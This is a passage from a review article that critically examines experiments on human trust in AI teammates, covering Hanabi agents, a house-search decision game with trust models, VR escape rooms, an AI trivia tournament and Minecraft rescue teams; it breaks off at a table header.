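This is plausible, since an experienced player has more habits that an unusual partner can disrupt. But the groups are small and loosely labeled, with "novices" including anyone who rated their experience at 5 or below on a seven-point scale. The reported statistics also imply that the comparison treated the three ratings from each person as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

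Hosea Siu, who led the study, told MIT Lincoln Laboratory that experts would probably show the same bias against an AI adviser for missile defence on a ship. The Hanabi experiment is weak evidence for this, because its experts played three games with Other-Play and got no explanation of its hints, whereas a navy can train a crew on a system before they depend on it. Experienced Hanabi players often agree on conventions before a game and discuss the game afterwards, but the experiment didn't let participants do either with the agents.

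### How far the evidence goes

A non-significant difference among 29 people does not prove that the two agents produced equal scores. Each game used a different shuffle of the deck, and some shuffles are much easier than others. Individual results also varied widely. One person scored 57 points more over three games with SmartBot, while the people with the next four largest gaps all did better with Other-Play. The researchers did not report an equivalence test, which would have required them to set a margin they considered negligible, such as one point per game, and rule out any larger difference.

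Score and preference could still diverge even if the averages were not equal, as happened with the four participants in the table. But three of those four stand out because they did so well with Other-Play, so their results don't show how common the pattern was.

The evidence on trust is weaker than the evidence on preference. After every game, participants rated the statement "I do not trust the agent", and neither the agent nor the player's experience had a significant effect on those ratings. The difference in trust appeared only in the final comparison, where participants answered seven other questions about the same two agents. Someone who disliked Other-Play might have marked it down on every question, including the one about trust.

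Siu and colleagues did not report a behavioural measure of trust. They could have counted how often players acted on a hint before knowing both the colour and number of the card. This count would have shown whether players who distrusted Other-Play also relied on it less.

The stakes were low, as in the arcade games. Everyone received a $10 gift card, and the highest scorer won another $50, which averages less than $2 per participant. With more at stake, participants might have tried harder to learn how Other-Play used its hints, or resented its mistakes even more.

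### The 2025 follow-up

The 2021 experiment used only two agents, so it could not show whether people disliked learned agents in general or Other-Play in particular. Siu, Peña and colleagues therefore tested eight agents with 241 people in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025). Each person played four games with each of two agents, again without knowing which was which, and the first game with each was for practice. Participants earned $5 plus $1 for each point of their average score, so the score mattered more to them than in 2021.

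The main outcome was a teamwork rating, the sum of a participant's answers to six statements. One statement was about trusting the agent "to do the right thing", while others covered predictability and understanding. The rating therefore measures how people regarded the agent as a partner, and trust is only one part of that.

An agent that moved at random received the lowest ratings, as expected. Some of the highest went to agents trained with Off-Belief Learning, a method Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) designed to prevent arbitrary codes. An agent trained at the method's first level interprets its partner's past moves as if they had been random. If the partner points out a green card, the agent concludes only that the card is green. It still assumes that both players will act sensibly from then on, so it learns to give useful facts and wait for them. It already knew the colour and number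 of more than 60% of the cards it played.

A second-level agent interprets its partner's moves as if a first-level agent had made them. It therefore expects hints to be useful and can draw simple inferences from them, somewhat as Ben did. Each higher level adds another step of reasoning. Hu and colleagues tested the agents with a program that imitated human players. The fourth-level agent averaged 16.76 points with it, compared with 8.55 for Other-Play.

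The 2025 ratings show that people can prefer learned agents to rule-based ones, which revises the earlier result. The meaning of an agent's hints seems to matter more than whether the agent learned them or a programmer wrote them. This is consistent with the Missile Command experiment, where people trusted an agent more when its errors followed a pattern.

*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) reports low ratings for a learned agent with narrower training. In the study, 94 students played Hanabi with a rule-based agent modelled on human play and with a learned agent that had trained only with the rule-based one. On a six-point scale of how cooperative the partner seemed, the learned agent averaged 2.4, compared with 3.7 for the rule-based agent and 4.1 for a human partner. The students did not rate their trust in these partners.

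Siu and colleagues describe the 2025 teamwork ratings of SmartBot and Other-Play as comparable and say that this supports their earlier findings, but participants in the 2021 experiment clearly preferred SmartBot. A difference in experience might explain the discrepancy. Only 93 of the 241 participants in 2025 rated their familiarity with Hanabi at 4 or higher, so most would have counted as novices in 2021, and novices had rated the two agents similarly. Most participants in 2025 also never played with both agents, and fewer people played with Other-Play than with any other agent.

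### Which measures predicted the ratings

Siu and colleagues also looked for properties of the agents that could predict the teamwork ratings, so that developers could build them into training. They measured most of these properties in games between agents. The table shows some of the correlations, with and without the random agent, which was extreme on many measures.

| Measure | Correlation with teamwork rating, all agents | Without the random agent |
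|---|---|---|
| Score with the human partner | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Score with a copy of itself | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Score with unrelated agents | 0.37 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Variety of the agent's moves | −0.09 (not significant) | 0.30 |
| How closely one player's move was linked to the next | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Discarding a card it knew it could play | −0.45 | −0.20 |

People's scores with an agent only weakly predicted how they rated it. With the random agent excluded, the correlation was 0.20, so score accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings. People tended to give higher ratings to agents they scored well with, but ratings varied widely among similar scores. This weak correlation is better evidence of a gap between performance and opinion than the p-value from 2021, because it doesn't require two agents to have equal scores.

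The other correlations are less secure. Every measure in the table except the first has one value per agent, so the analysis compares only eight agents, or seven without the random one, however many people took part. The three Off-Belief agents resemble one another in many ways, and any property they share could appear to predict high ratings. The link between successive moves has the largest correlation, but the researchers fitted a curve in which ratings peaked at a middle value, and they doubted that the same peak would apply to other tasks.

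Siu and colleagues also conclude that an agent's scores with other agents predict people's ratings of it better than its scores with people do. This result depends on which agents and scores they include. An agent's score with a copy of itself was the better predictor only when the analysis included the random agent.

Their figures on obvious mistakes also need to be read with care. They estimate that if an agent discarded playable cards on an extra 1% of its turns, its teamwork rating would fall by about nine points on a 35-point scale. But no agent except the random one did this on more than about 0.5% of its turns, so the estimate goes beyond the data.

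Players' reactions are more direct evidence that such mistakes matter. Players could click a button to mark their partner's last move as questionable, and the researchers deliberately gave no examples of what should count. Of the clicks that followed an agent playing a card, 43% were for plays where the agent's information already showed the card was unplayable. These moves made up only about 1% of turns in games between agents. The button recorded which moves bothered people, but not whether they were less willing to act on the agent's next hint.

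## A house-search game that records trust after every decision

Researchers at the University of Michigan built a game in Unreal Engine in which players rate their trust in an agent after every decision. The Hanabi players rated their partners only after whole games, so their ratings could not show which moves had raised or lowered trust. The Michigan researchers have used their game to model how trust changes from one decision to the next and to test whether people trust an agent more when it shares their priorities.

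### The soldier, the drone and the armoured robot

The player is a soldier who searches a town's houses one by one, and some of the houses contain gunmen. A drone scans each house first. An agent then recommends either walking straight in or sending for an armoured robot, and the player decides. The scenario simplifies US military projects in which air and ground robots give people recommendations.

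| Player's choice | Threat in the house | No threat |
|---|---|---|
| Send for the robot | Lose about 10 seconds | Lose about 10 seconds |
| Walk straight in | Lose 5 health points | Lose nothing |

The better choice depends on how likely a threat is and on how much the player values health compared with time.

*Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) reports a study in which 46 adults each searched 100 houses. One participant failed an attention check and was excluded from the analysis. The study paid $20 plus a bonus of up to $10, which depended on participants' speed and the soldier's remaining health. Participants knew that the drone was imperfect but not how reliable it was. After each house, they moved a slider on a 100-point scale to show how much they trusted the recommendations. The task took 51.5 minutes on average,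 so they gave a rating about every half minute.

The researchers later revised the game in response to players' comments. The new version shows the drone's estimate of the chance of a threat and the average search time with and without the robot, so that players can decide for themselves. Each mission has 40 houses, 23 of them with threats, and a 25-minute limit. Sending for the robot takes about 15 seconds. The slider screen also shows players the drone's estimate, the recommendation, their own choice and the result again, and the mission clock stops while they answer.

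### Predicting trust from successes and failures

The Michigan researchers predict these ratings with a model from Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*. It treats a person's trust after each round as a random quantity with a Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers, α and β. The predicted trust is the mean of the distribution:

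predicted trust after round i = αᵢ / (αᵢ + βᵢ)

The symbols have these meanings:

- αᵢ is the person's accumulated positive experience after round i, and βᵢ is their accumulated negative experience.
- α₀ and β₀ are the starting values, which represent the attitude the person brings to the game.
- wˢ is the amount a success adds to α.
- wᶠ is the amount a failure adds to β.

A success leaves β unchanged and a failure leaves α unchanged. Suppose a player starts with α₀ = 6 and β₀ = 4, and that failures count twice as much as successes (wˢ = 1, wᶠ = 2).

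| Round | Agent's result | α | β | Predicted trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 6 | 4 | 6/10 = 0.60 |
| 1 | Success | 7 | 4 | 7/11 ≈ 0.64 |
| 2 | Success | 8 | 4 | 8/12 ≈ 0.67 |
| 3 | Failure | 8 | 6 | 8/14 ≈ 0.57 |
| 4 | Success | 9 | 6 | 9/15 = 0.60 |

After three successes and one failure, the player is back where they started.

The model weights successes and failures separately because failures usually change trust more. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, measured this with 75 people who had an automated aid to help them recognize pictures. Correct advice raised trust by 1.2 to 1.9 points on a 100-point scale, while wrong advice lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0.

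The model also makes trust settle down over time, because each new round is a smaller part of the accumulated total. If the agent in the example succeeded in 75 of 100 rounds, α would be 81 and β would be 54, so predicted trust would again be 0.60. One more failure would lower it by only 0.009, compared with almost 0.10 in round 3. In the long run, predicted trust approaches

r × wˢ / (r × wˢ + (1 − r) × wᶠ)

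where r is the agent's reliability. With equal weights this is simply r, but the player in the example would settle at 0.60 with an agent that is right 75% of the time. That looks like poor calibration, though it may not be. The ends of a trust slider mean no trust and complete trust, so a player who sets it to 60 is not necessarily estimating that the agent is right 60% of the time.

The researchers fit the four parameters (α₀, β₀, wˢ and wᶠ) to each person's ratings. Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people in a simulated drone surveillance task, and its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two older models, which they adapted to use the same information, had errors of 0.101 and 0.139. In the house-search game the error was 0.127, or about 13 points on the slider. These predictions still depend on asking people about their trust. In the game, the model learned from each player's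 first 20 ratings and then received a new one every five houses.

Because the model is simple, its prediction for a given set of parameters depends only on the number of successes and failures, not their order. The model also assumes that the agent's ability never changes and that the player learns immediately whether the agent succeeded.

### Three patterns of trust

Bhat and colleagues then sorted the 45 players with k-means clustering, a method that groups people whose scores are close together. They used two scores, which were the average logarithm of a player's trust ratings and the model's error in predicting them. They settled on three groups, which Guo and Yang had also found:

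- "Bayesian decision makers" had fairly high trust that the model predicted well.
- "Disbelievers" had low trust that the model also predicted well.
- "Oscillators" had trust that changed rapidly and was hard to predict.

The name "Bayesian" implies more than the method can show. A player who set the slider to 80 and never moved it would be easy to predict and would probably be placed in the "Bayesian" group without having learned anything from the agent. The oscillators are the people the model fits badly, and they may change their ratings for different reasons.

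*Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (Chung and Yang, 2024) found the same three groups among 130 people doing a different task. Participants used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on target while an automated detector warned of people in drone photographs. The detector was right only 62% to 70% of the time, but checking the photographs meant leaving the joystick task.

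| | Bayesian decision makers | Disbelievers | Oscillators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 91 | 25 | 14 |
| Model's prediction error | 0.057 | 0.064 | 0.243 |
| Followed the detector without checking | 42% | 18% | 40% |
| Checked the photographs | 51% | 78% | 54% |
| Total score (maximum 1,500) | 1,082 | 963 | 1,087 |

The researchers formed the groups from trust ratings alone, so the differences in checking are evidence that the ratings relate to behaviour. Disbelievers checked more and lost points on the joystick task, but did not score significantly better at detecting threats. Oscillators gave far less steady ratings than the Bayesian group but relied on the detector about as much.

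The researchers want to identify these groups in advance so that an agent could treat them differently. In both studies, disbelievers had lower expectations of automation before they started, and were less extroverted than oscillators. Chung and Yang also built a decision tree that predicted a person's group from seven traits with 70% accuracy. Putting everyone in the Bayesian group would be equally accurate, since 91 of the 130 people belonged there. The tree did identify 88% of disbelievers and all the oscillators, but the researchers had chosen the seven traits using data from everyone, including the people they later tested the tree on, so a fair test would need new participants.

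### An agent that adopts the player's priorities

Two sensible players can make different choices at the same house because one cares more about health and the other about time. Suppose that an injury and a delay are each a loss of 10 units before weighting, and that a player gives health a weight of w and time a weight of 1 − w. If the chance of a threat is p, the expected loss is 10 × w × p from walking in and 10 × (1 − w) from using the robot. At a house with a 40% chance of a threat, the expected losses are as follows.

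| Weight on health | Cost of walking in | Cost of the robot | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.2 | 2 | Robot |
| 0.6 | 2.4 | 4 | Walk in |

An agent with the second set of weights would give bad advice to a player with the first, even if its information about the house were perfect. Researchers call matching an agent's priorities to a person's "value alignment". Bhat and Shi (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, compared three agents:

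- The non-learner assumed that the player had the same weights as itself.
- The non-adaptive learner estimated the player's weights and used them to predict the player's trust and choices, but based its advice on its own weights.
- The adaptive learner estimated the player's weights and based its advice on them.

The learning agents used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what someone values from what they do. Each agent kept a probability for every weight the player might place on health and updated these probabilities after each choice. It assumed that the player would follow its advice with a probability equal to their trust, and would otherwise decide for themselves, usually picking the option with the lower expected loss.

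For example, suppose the agent advises walking in and the player's trust is 0.6. Deciding alone, a player who cares mostly about time might walk in with probability 0.9, and one who cares mostly about health with probability 0.2. Given the advice, the first player walks in with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96 and the second with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68, so the agent learns little about the player's priorities if the player walks in. But the first player sends for the robot against the agent's advice with probability 0.04 and the second with probability 0.32, so a refusal is strong evidence that the player values health. The calculation treats trust as the probability of following advice, which is doubtful because Patton and Wickens found a weak link between trust and reliance.

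Bhat and Shi ran two experiments with University of Michigan students, 30 in the first and 24 in the second. Everyone played one mission with each agent, in varying order. In the first experiment, the agents started with a good estimate of players' weights, based on data from earlier players. In the second, they started by treating every weight as equally likely.

| | Non-learner | Non-adaptive learner | Adaptive learner |
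|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1: good starting estimate** | | | |
| Average trust (0–1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Choices that matched the advice (of 40) | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Intention to rely on the agent (1–7) | 4.34 | 4.10 | 3.70 |
| Team performance | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| **Experiment 2: no starting estimate** | | | |
| Average trust (0–1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Choices that matched the advice (of 40) | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
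| Intention to rely on the agent (1–7) | 2.16 | 2.38 | 3.58 |
| Team performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

In the first experiment, adapting to the player made no significant difference to trust, agreement, workload or performance, probably because most players had similar priorities and the starting estimate already suited them. The only significant difference was that players intended to rely less on the adaptive learner than on the non-learner. Bhat and Shi suggest that the adaptive learner's small adjustments made it less predictable. That explanation would fit the Missile Command results, but the difference could also be due to chance, since they tested seven measures.

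In the second experiment, players trusted the adaptive learner much more than either alternative. They also found it less frustrating and thought they performed better with it. Their actual performance, which combined remaining health and time according to each player's stated priorities, did not differ significantly between the agents. With only 24 players and widely varying scores, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement in performance.

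The fixed agents were also a weak baseline. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023) reports a 12-person study with the same design, in which the fixed agents' weights came from the same uninformed starting point. Players tended to care more about health, so these agents' advice suited few of them. The second experiment therefore shows that adapting is better than keeping a poor guess, while the first suggests that a good guess about the whole group may work just as well as adapting to each person.

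*Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) reports the same data from the 24 players and notes that they made very similar choices whichever agent advised them, probably because the screen gave them enough information to decide alone. Players agreed more often with the adaptive learner because its advice had moved towards what they were already doing, so the higher agreement is not evidence that they relied on it more. It may show only that people trust an adviser who agrees with them, and such an adviser is little help to someone whose own judgement is poor.

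The 2024 paper also reports a simulation in which the chance of a threat varied. Mismatched priorities reduced trust when threats were common but had little effect when threats were rare. The simulated players followed the trust model described above, so this result is a prediction of the model, not evidence of how people behave. The experiments with people did not test this prediction, because threats were always in 23 of the 40 houses.

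Bhat and colleagues also question whether a person's own values are always best for the task. Trained users, for instance, may have to follow their organisation's rules on how to balance speed against safety. An agent that copied each user's preferences could earn their trust by helping them break those rules.

### Asking about trust may change it

More frequent trust ratings make the model more accurate. Its typical error was 0.059 when Guo and Yang gave it a new rating every two trials, and 0.085 when they gave it one every 25 trials. They also point out that people with a heavy workload may not have time to keep reporting their trust.

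Rating the agent might also change how much players trust it. A player who has to grade the agent after every house may notice failures they would otherwise have ignored, or feel they should move the slider whenever something happens. The revised rating screen could strengthen this effect by showing the latest advice next to its result. Pausing the clock removes the temptation to rush, but it also gives players 40 breaks per mission to think about the agent, which a soldier under threat would not have.

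None of these experiments included a comparison group that rated trust only at the end, so the results don't show whether repeated ratings change people's final trust or their willingness to follow advice. Comparisons between the three agents are the most reliable results, because players rated all three equally often. The experiments provide weaker evidence of how quickly trust would rise or fall without repeated ratings.

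### Good advice can turn out badly

In the house-search game, the model counts a recommendation as a success if, in hindsight, following it would have given a better immediate result than doing the opposite. At the house with a 40% chance of a threat, using the robot was the right choice for a player with a weight of 0.8 on health. But 60% of such houses contain no threat, so the robot wastes time there and the model records a failure. An agent could therefore give the best possible advice at every one of these houses and still be recorded as failing more often than it succeeded.

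In the simulation, trust was generally very low when the agent and the player were both extremely cautious, even though their priorities matched. The agent chose what was best on average, but the simulated player judged it by the actual outcome, and the robot usually turned out to be unnecessary.

Real players seem to react similarly. In the clustering study, Bhat and colleagues present one player's ratings as typical, and these often fell after a recommendation turned out worse than its opposite would have. Players of that version had less information for judging advice by anything other than its outcome, because the drone's threat estimate was added to the display only later.

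Yang and colleagues found more direct evidence that results affect trust. Their participants first chose which of two pictures they had seen before, then received the aid's advice and gave a final answer. When a participant was right at first and the aid was wrong, trust fell by 5.0 points if the participant switched to the wrong answer and by 3.7 if they kept the right one. However, participants decided for themselves when to switch and may have done so when they were less sure, so the two cases may have differed in more than the final answer. When the aid was right, the final answer had no significant effect on trust.

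### Two advisers and a delayed result

Players of the house-search game know which recommendation led to which result. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) studied a naval game in which this is much harder to tell. The player commands five aircraft, which can defend the player's own carrier or attack the enemy's. Once a minute for up to seven minutes, one AI adviser recommends how many aircraft should defend and another recommends how many should attack. A player can therefore receive up to 14 recommendations before seeing the final score.

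The timing of the defence affected the score much more than the timing of the attack. Players did best when they sent defenders late and a few at a time, because each aircraft stayed active for at most two minutes. The defence adviser tended to recommend sending several at once as soon as the enemy arrived, so players could do better by overriding it.

Parakh and Feigh analysed six games from each of 26 people, who earned between $15 and $25 depending on performance. After a bad result, players often kept the same pattern of defence but attacked later in the next game. They did this much less often after a good result (p = 0.002). After heavy losses they also moved towards more cautious strategies overall (p = 0.043), although the best defence was a riskier one. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong decisions and the wrong adviser.

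The evidence that players changed the wrong thing is stronger than the evidence about blame. Aircraft that have not attacked can still defend, so a player who delays the attack may have correctly concluded that the defence was too weak. Parakh and Feigh suggest this explanation, in which the player identified the problem but chose a poor remedy. The games also varied in difficulty, so some losses may have had little to do with either adviser.

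After each game, players rated their trust in each adviser from 1 to 5 and reported whether either had made a completely incorrect suggestion. Parakh and Feigh did not analyse these answers, which could show whether players who delayed their attack had lost trust in the attack adviser or in the defence adviser.

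## Virtual escape rooms and the choice of a partner

Players of the house-search game could refuse an agent's advice but could not choose a different partner. Researchers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), a US defence and space research centre, asked people whether they would rather escape from a virtual room with a human or with a bot. In a later trivia tournament, teams could silence an artificial teammate when they expected it to lose them points. Both experiments use the decision to work with an agent as a sign of trust, but players in the tournament had much better information for making that decision.

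### A lever, a platform and rising acid

In *ESCAPE with PARTNER*, Marble, Greenberg and colleagues (2020) wanted players to feel that a partner's actions could hurt them. Each participant wore a virtual-reality (VR) headset and worked with a partner to escape four rooms by moving objects, pressing buttons and standing on levers. The exit worked only when both partners had reached it.

In one puzzle, the first player has to fetch a tool by jumping between high platforms. The platforms stay in place only while the second player stands on a lever. Meanwhile, the floor around the lever slowly fills with acid that will kill the second player's character. The second player could jump to safety at any time, but the first player would then probably fall.

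The player jumping between platforms needs the partner to stay on the lever, and the partner needs the jumper to finish before the acid gets too deep. Each player is therefore vulnerable and uncertain, as Lee and See's definition of trust requires.

Nobody is in real danger, though when a character dies, the player usually experiences a fast simulated fall, which is mildly unpleasant in a headset. Julie Marble, who led the work, explained the reasoning in *Teaching a Computer To Read Your Mind*, an article from AFCEA, a US association for military communications and electronics. She said ethics boards don't like researchers to put people at risk, but VR can make people feel they are about to fall off a cliff when they are safe. The team's later chapter, *Platforms for Assessing Relationships*, adds that researchers are reluctant to expose physical robots to players' mistakes because the robots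 are expensive.

*The Effects of Virtual Height Exposure on Postural Control and Psychophysiological Stress* found that virtual heights caused distress and a physical stress response, both stronger in people with a fear of heights. The same jump may therefore make one player feel much more vulnerable than another. Marble and colleagues did not report how frightened their participants were. They had recruited people who enjoyed video games and had played the puzzle game Portal 2, and many of them were probably used to seeing their character die. A headset also can't put a robot physically beside the player, and a robot's physical presence mattered to some participants in *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (2026).

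### Two partners who played alike

The researchers recruited 31 APL staff members and analysed data from 28, after software problems affected the other three. Everyone played the four rooms in the same order, with a limit of seven minutes per room to avoid motion sickness. They played one of the first two rooms with a human and the other with a bot, with the order of partners randomised, and did the same for the last two.

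The human partner was always the same member of the research team, an experienced gamer who played from another room. He followed a partial script so that he would not be much faster or more skilful than the bot. Partners used pointer beams and other visual signals to direct each other's attention, and could not speak or send text.

The bot was a finite-state machine, a program that switches between prepared routines according to fixed rules. It had the full solution to each puzzle, unlike the human players. Marble told AFCEA that it could still get stuck. When that happened, the staff member who played the human could take over and move it to a suitable state. The bot's rounds were therefore sometimes a Wizard of Oz study, and the paper does not report how often he stepped in.

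The researchers asked participants three times which kind of partner they wanted. The last time, the researchers told every participant they were in first place and asked which partner they would want if they had to come back for a tie-break.

| When participants chose | Share who chose a human |
|---|---|
| Before room 1 | Half |
| Before room 3 | About 68% |
| For a hypothetical tie-break, after room 4 | About 90% |

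With 28 participants, these shares correspond to about 14, 19 and 25 people. If everyone had chosen by tossing a coin, a split at least as uneven as 19 to 9 would occur about 9% of the time, so the midway result is only weak evidence of a preference. A split of 25 to 3 would almost never occur by chance.

Participants could not reliably tell which partner they had played with. Several thought they had played at least three rooms with a bot, and others thought they had never played with one. Marble and colleagues concluded that trust does not depend on capability alone, because people came to prefer the human even though the bot could perform as well.

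The two partners may not have performed equally well. Scores in the first two rooms were slightly higher with the human, and problems with room 3 kept the researchers from testing the difference properly. The researchers had also restrained the human and sometimes rescued the bot, which made the two partners harder to tell apart. The participants' confusion therefore shows that the disguise worked, but not that a bot would pass for a person without help.

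### Why players may have chosen a human

Room 3 was much harder than the researchers had intended. Only one participant escaped, though most might have done so with another 30 seconds. Nearly everyone therefore failed a room between their second and third choices of partner. Frustration can affect how people treat an agent. In *Happiness improves perceptions and game performance in an escape room* (2025), a study of 46 students, happy players rated a robot differently from angry ones, and anger made players more willing to follow its instructions. Because all the APL participants played the rooms in the same order, the experiment cannot separate the effect of more experience with the partners from the effect of harder rooms.

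The stakes also differed across the three questions. Before room 1, players might have picked the bot out of curiosity. Marble and colleagues mention "a desire to press all the buttons" as a possible explanation, and people recruited because they like games may be especially curious. By the end, players had tried both partners, and the question was about winning a championship. For these reasons, the share choosing a human could have risen even if trust in the bot had not fallen.

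The researchers assigned partners regardless of the participants' choices, and the tie-break was also hypothetical. The measure is therefore closer to a questionnaire about partners than to a record of reliance.

Choosing a human may also reflect a stereotype about machines. Participants rated the performance of partners they assumed were human at 4.8 out of 7 on average, and that of assumed bots at 4.14. Yet in the two easier rooms, participants scored higher when they assumed their partner was a bot. They may have rated a partner lower because they thought it was a machine, or they may have seen a partner play badly and concluded that it was a machine.

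In *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*, Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) studied which partners people chose separately from what they expected of those partners. Across three experiments, 975 people played an investment game with other people and with bots running on the language model GPT-4o. In each round, a player with 10 points could keep them or invest them in one of two candidates. The investment tripled, and the chosen candidate decided how much to return.

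When labels showed which candidates were bots, players at first chose bots 36% of the time and humans 53% of the time, although they did not expect bots to return less. The bots in fact returned more than humans did, and players gradually learned this. In the second half of the ten-round game, they chose bots 54% of the time and humans 39%.

Without labels, players struggled to learn which kind of partner was better. They credited humans with some of the bots' generosity and blamed bots for some of the humans' selfishness. The APL participants similarly could not connect a good or bad round to the right kind of partner, so they had to rely on guesses and what they already believed about humans and machines. A fixed stereotype would not explain why so many more of them chose a human at the end, but talk of a championship may have brought out a prejudice that curiosity had hidden.

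People who would rather have a human partner might still rely on a machine. In *Trust in an AI Versus a Human Teammate*, Zhang, Chong and colleagues (2023) had people solve chess puzzles and design trusses with an AI teammate, which the researchers sometimes presented as another person. Participants accepted its decisions more often when they knew it was an AI, although knowing this did not affect the team's performance. By contrast, *Human-Machine Interactions*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes an online cooperation game with almost 700 people in which bots were more successful when people took them for humans.

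Some experimenters therefore record separately which adviser people choose and how much they rely on it. *Measuring trust with the Wayfinding Task*, for example, counts both how often people ask each virtual character for directions and how often they follow the advice. The lever puzzle could provide a similar check if the software recorded how long a player stays on the lever as the acid rises, or how long they hesitate before jumping. Marble and colleagues hoped to find objective measures of this kind, but their 2020 results cover only performance, ratings and the choice of partner.

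They call their data preliminary, and the later chapter describes the experiment as a limited pilot. Marble passed the platform to the Naval Postgraduate School in California for further experiments and developed a successor, PARTI, a flat-screen game in which teams of three escape from a room. PARTI lets researchers study larger teams, but players lose the sensation of height that made the original game feel dangerous.

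### Muting an AI in a trivia tournament

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied a choice that did affect the game. In two trivia tournaments, one in person and one online, 23 experienced players formed nine teams and played 24 games with the help of 16 AI agents. Before playing, each team picked two agents, which it knew only by nicknames such as "Magicarp".

In the part of the game that tested delegation, a moderator read a series of clues that became steadily easier. Any human or AI could buzz in and answer at any point. A correct answer earned 10 points, while a wrong one before the end of the question lost the team 5 and barred all its members from trying again. Between questions, a team could mute an AI for the rest of the game. A team that left an AI unmuted let it answer on the team's behalf without anyone checking the answer first.

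One agent heard a clue about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat and answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team asked to mute the agent immediately.

An AI's recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of whether a team muted it. Teams also muted AIs up to 30% more on topics that were difficult for AIs, such as music and spatial reasoning, and let them answer on literature and military history.

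Deciding when to delegate also requires players to judge their own ability. AIs were wrong on 29.4% of their buzzes and humans on 20.0%. If every wrong answer costs 5 points, an average AI buzz is worth

10 × 0.706 − 5 × 0.294 ≈ 5.6 points,

and an average human buzz is worth 10 × 0.8 − 5 × 0.2 = 7 points. An AI that is right 70% of the time therefore helps a team whose humans don't know the answer, but hurts one whose humans would have answered correctly a few clues later.

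The teams' choice of agents also tended to follow performance. In the in-person tournament, the rank correlation between how highly teams valued an agent in the draft and the points it earned was 0.76. Online, it was 0.57, which was not statistically significant with only eight agents. Unlike the APL participants, these players could see which agent had made each mistake. But like the Hanabi players who compared two artificial partners, they were choosing between AIs, so their choices don't show whether they would have preferred a human.

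### Good decisions at the wrong time

The researchers estimate that eight of the nine teams earned more points by muting their AIs at times than they would have by leaving them active throughout. The exception was a strong team that muted too readily. The eight teams that benefited captured 79% of the gain they could have made if they had known every question and every AI answer in advance. These figures are approximate because nobody can know whether a human would have answered correctly if the AI had stayed silent. They also exclude points from the bonus questions that followed.

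The timing was much less accurate. Only 9% of mutings came at the best moment, while 73% came too late and 18% too early. Real teams have no reason to mute an AI until they see it make mistakes, so some lateness is unavoidable and not a sign of too much trust.

The size of the timing errors is less clear. Gor and colleagues report that the early mutings came 9.8 questions too soon on average, and that mutings as a whole came 3.4 questions too soon. These figures do not fit together. Even if every late muting had been late by only one question, the overall average would be

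0.73 × 1 − 0.18 × 9.8 ≈ −1.0,

or about one question too soon. The results show that teams rarely chose the best moment, but they are not a sound basis for saying how far teams erred on average, or in which direction.

The players' expertise makes the tournament more relevant to skilled work than most game experiments are. They had competed for an average of 3.2 years and cared about winning, although the prizes totalled only $600. But they had little time to get to know the agents, and the question writers had targeted AI's weaknesses. The agents used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now far behind the best available, so their error rates are out of date.

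Teams could mute an AI if they distrusted its buzzing but valued its knowledge, because they still saw its suggestions in the bonus questions. In those questions, the humans agreed on an answer, saw what both AIs suggested, and then gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 42.8% to 81.7%. They failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9% of the cases where it would have helped, and abandoned their own correct answer for a wrong one in 1.7% of cases.

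These low error rates depend heavily on how often an AI agreed with the team. In 604 of the 666 cases used to calculate the over-reliance figure, at least one AI supported the team's correct answer, so the players had little reason to change it. When neither AI supported it, the players abandoned it in 8 of 62 cases (12.9%). Agreement could also mislead them. When one AI backed the team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, the players rejected the right answer in 20 of 31 cases.

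## Rescue teams with an artificial adviser in Minecraft

The trivia teams could compare their AIs' answers with the correct ones. Advice about teamwork is harder to judge, because a team can't know how its mission would have gone without it. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded a series of experiments on such advice in Minecraft, a video game in which players explore a world made of blocks. *Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST)* (Elliott and Sandberg, 2021) describes the programme's aim as building AI coaches that infer people's goals and beliefs, predict what they will need, and step in to help.

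Researchers at Arizona State University (ASU) began testing people in 2020, when the pandemic ruled out laboratory sessions. They chose Minecraft partly because it was easy to customise, according to ASU News' *Teaching AI about social intelligence through Minecraft*. The game environment was based on Malmo, Microsoft's open-source platform for AI research in Minecraft. *Inferring Player and Team Models in a Minecraft Search-and-Rescue Task* (Pynadath, Gurney and colleagues, 2022) describes the first three rounds of experiments. People searched a building alone in Study 1 and in teams of three in Study 2. In Study 3, most teams had an artificial adviser.

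### Three roles in a collapsed building

*Individual and team profiling to support theory of mind* (Bendell, Williams and colleagues, 2024) reports on Study 3, in which 113 three-person teams rescued victims from a partly collapsed building. Any player could carry a victim, but each role had abilities and information that the others lacked.

| Role | Special ability | Private information | Speed |
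|---|---|---|---|
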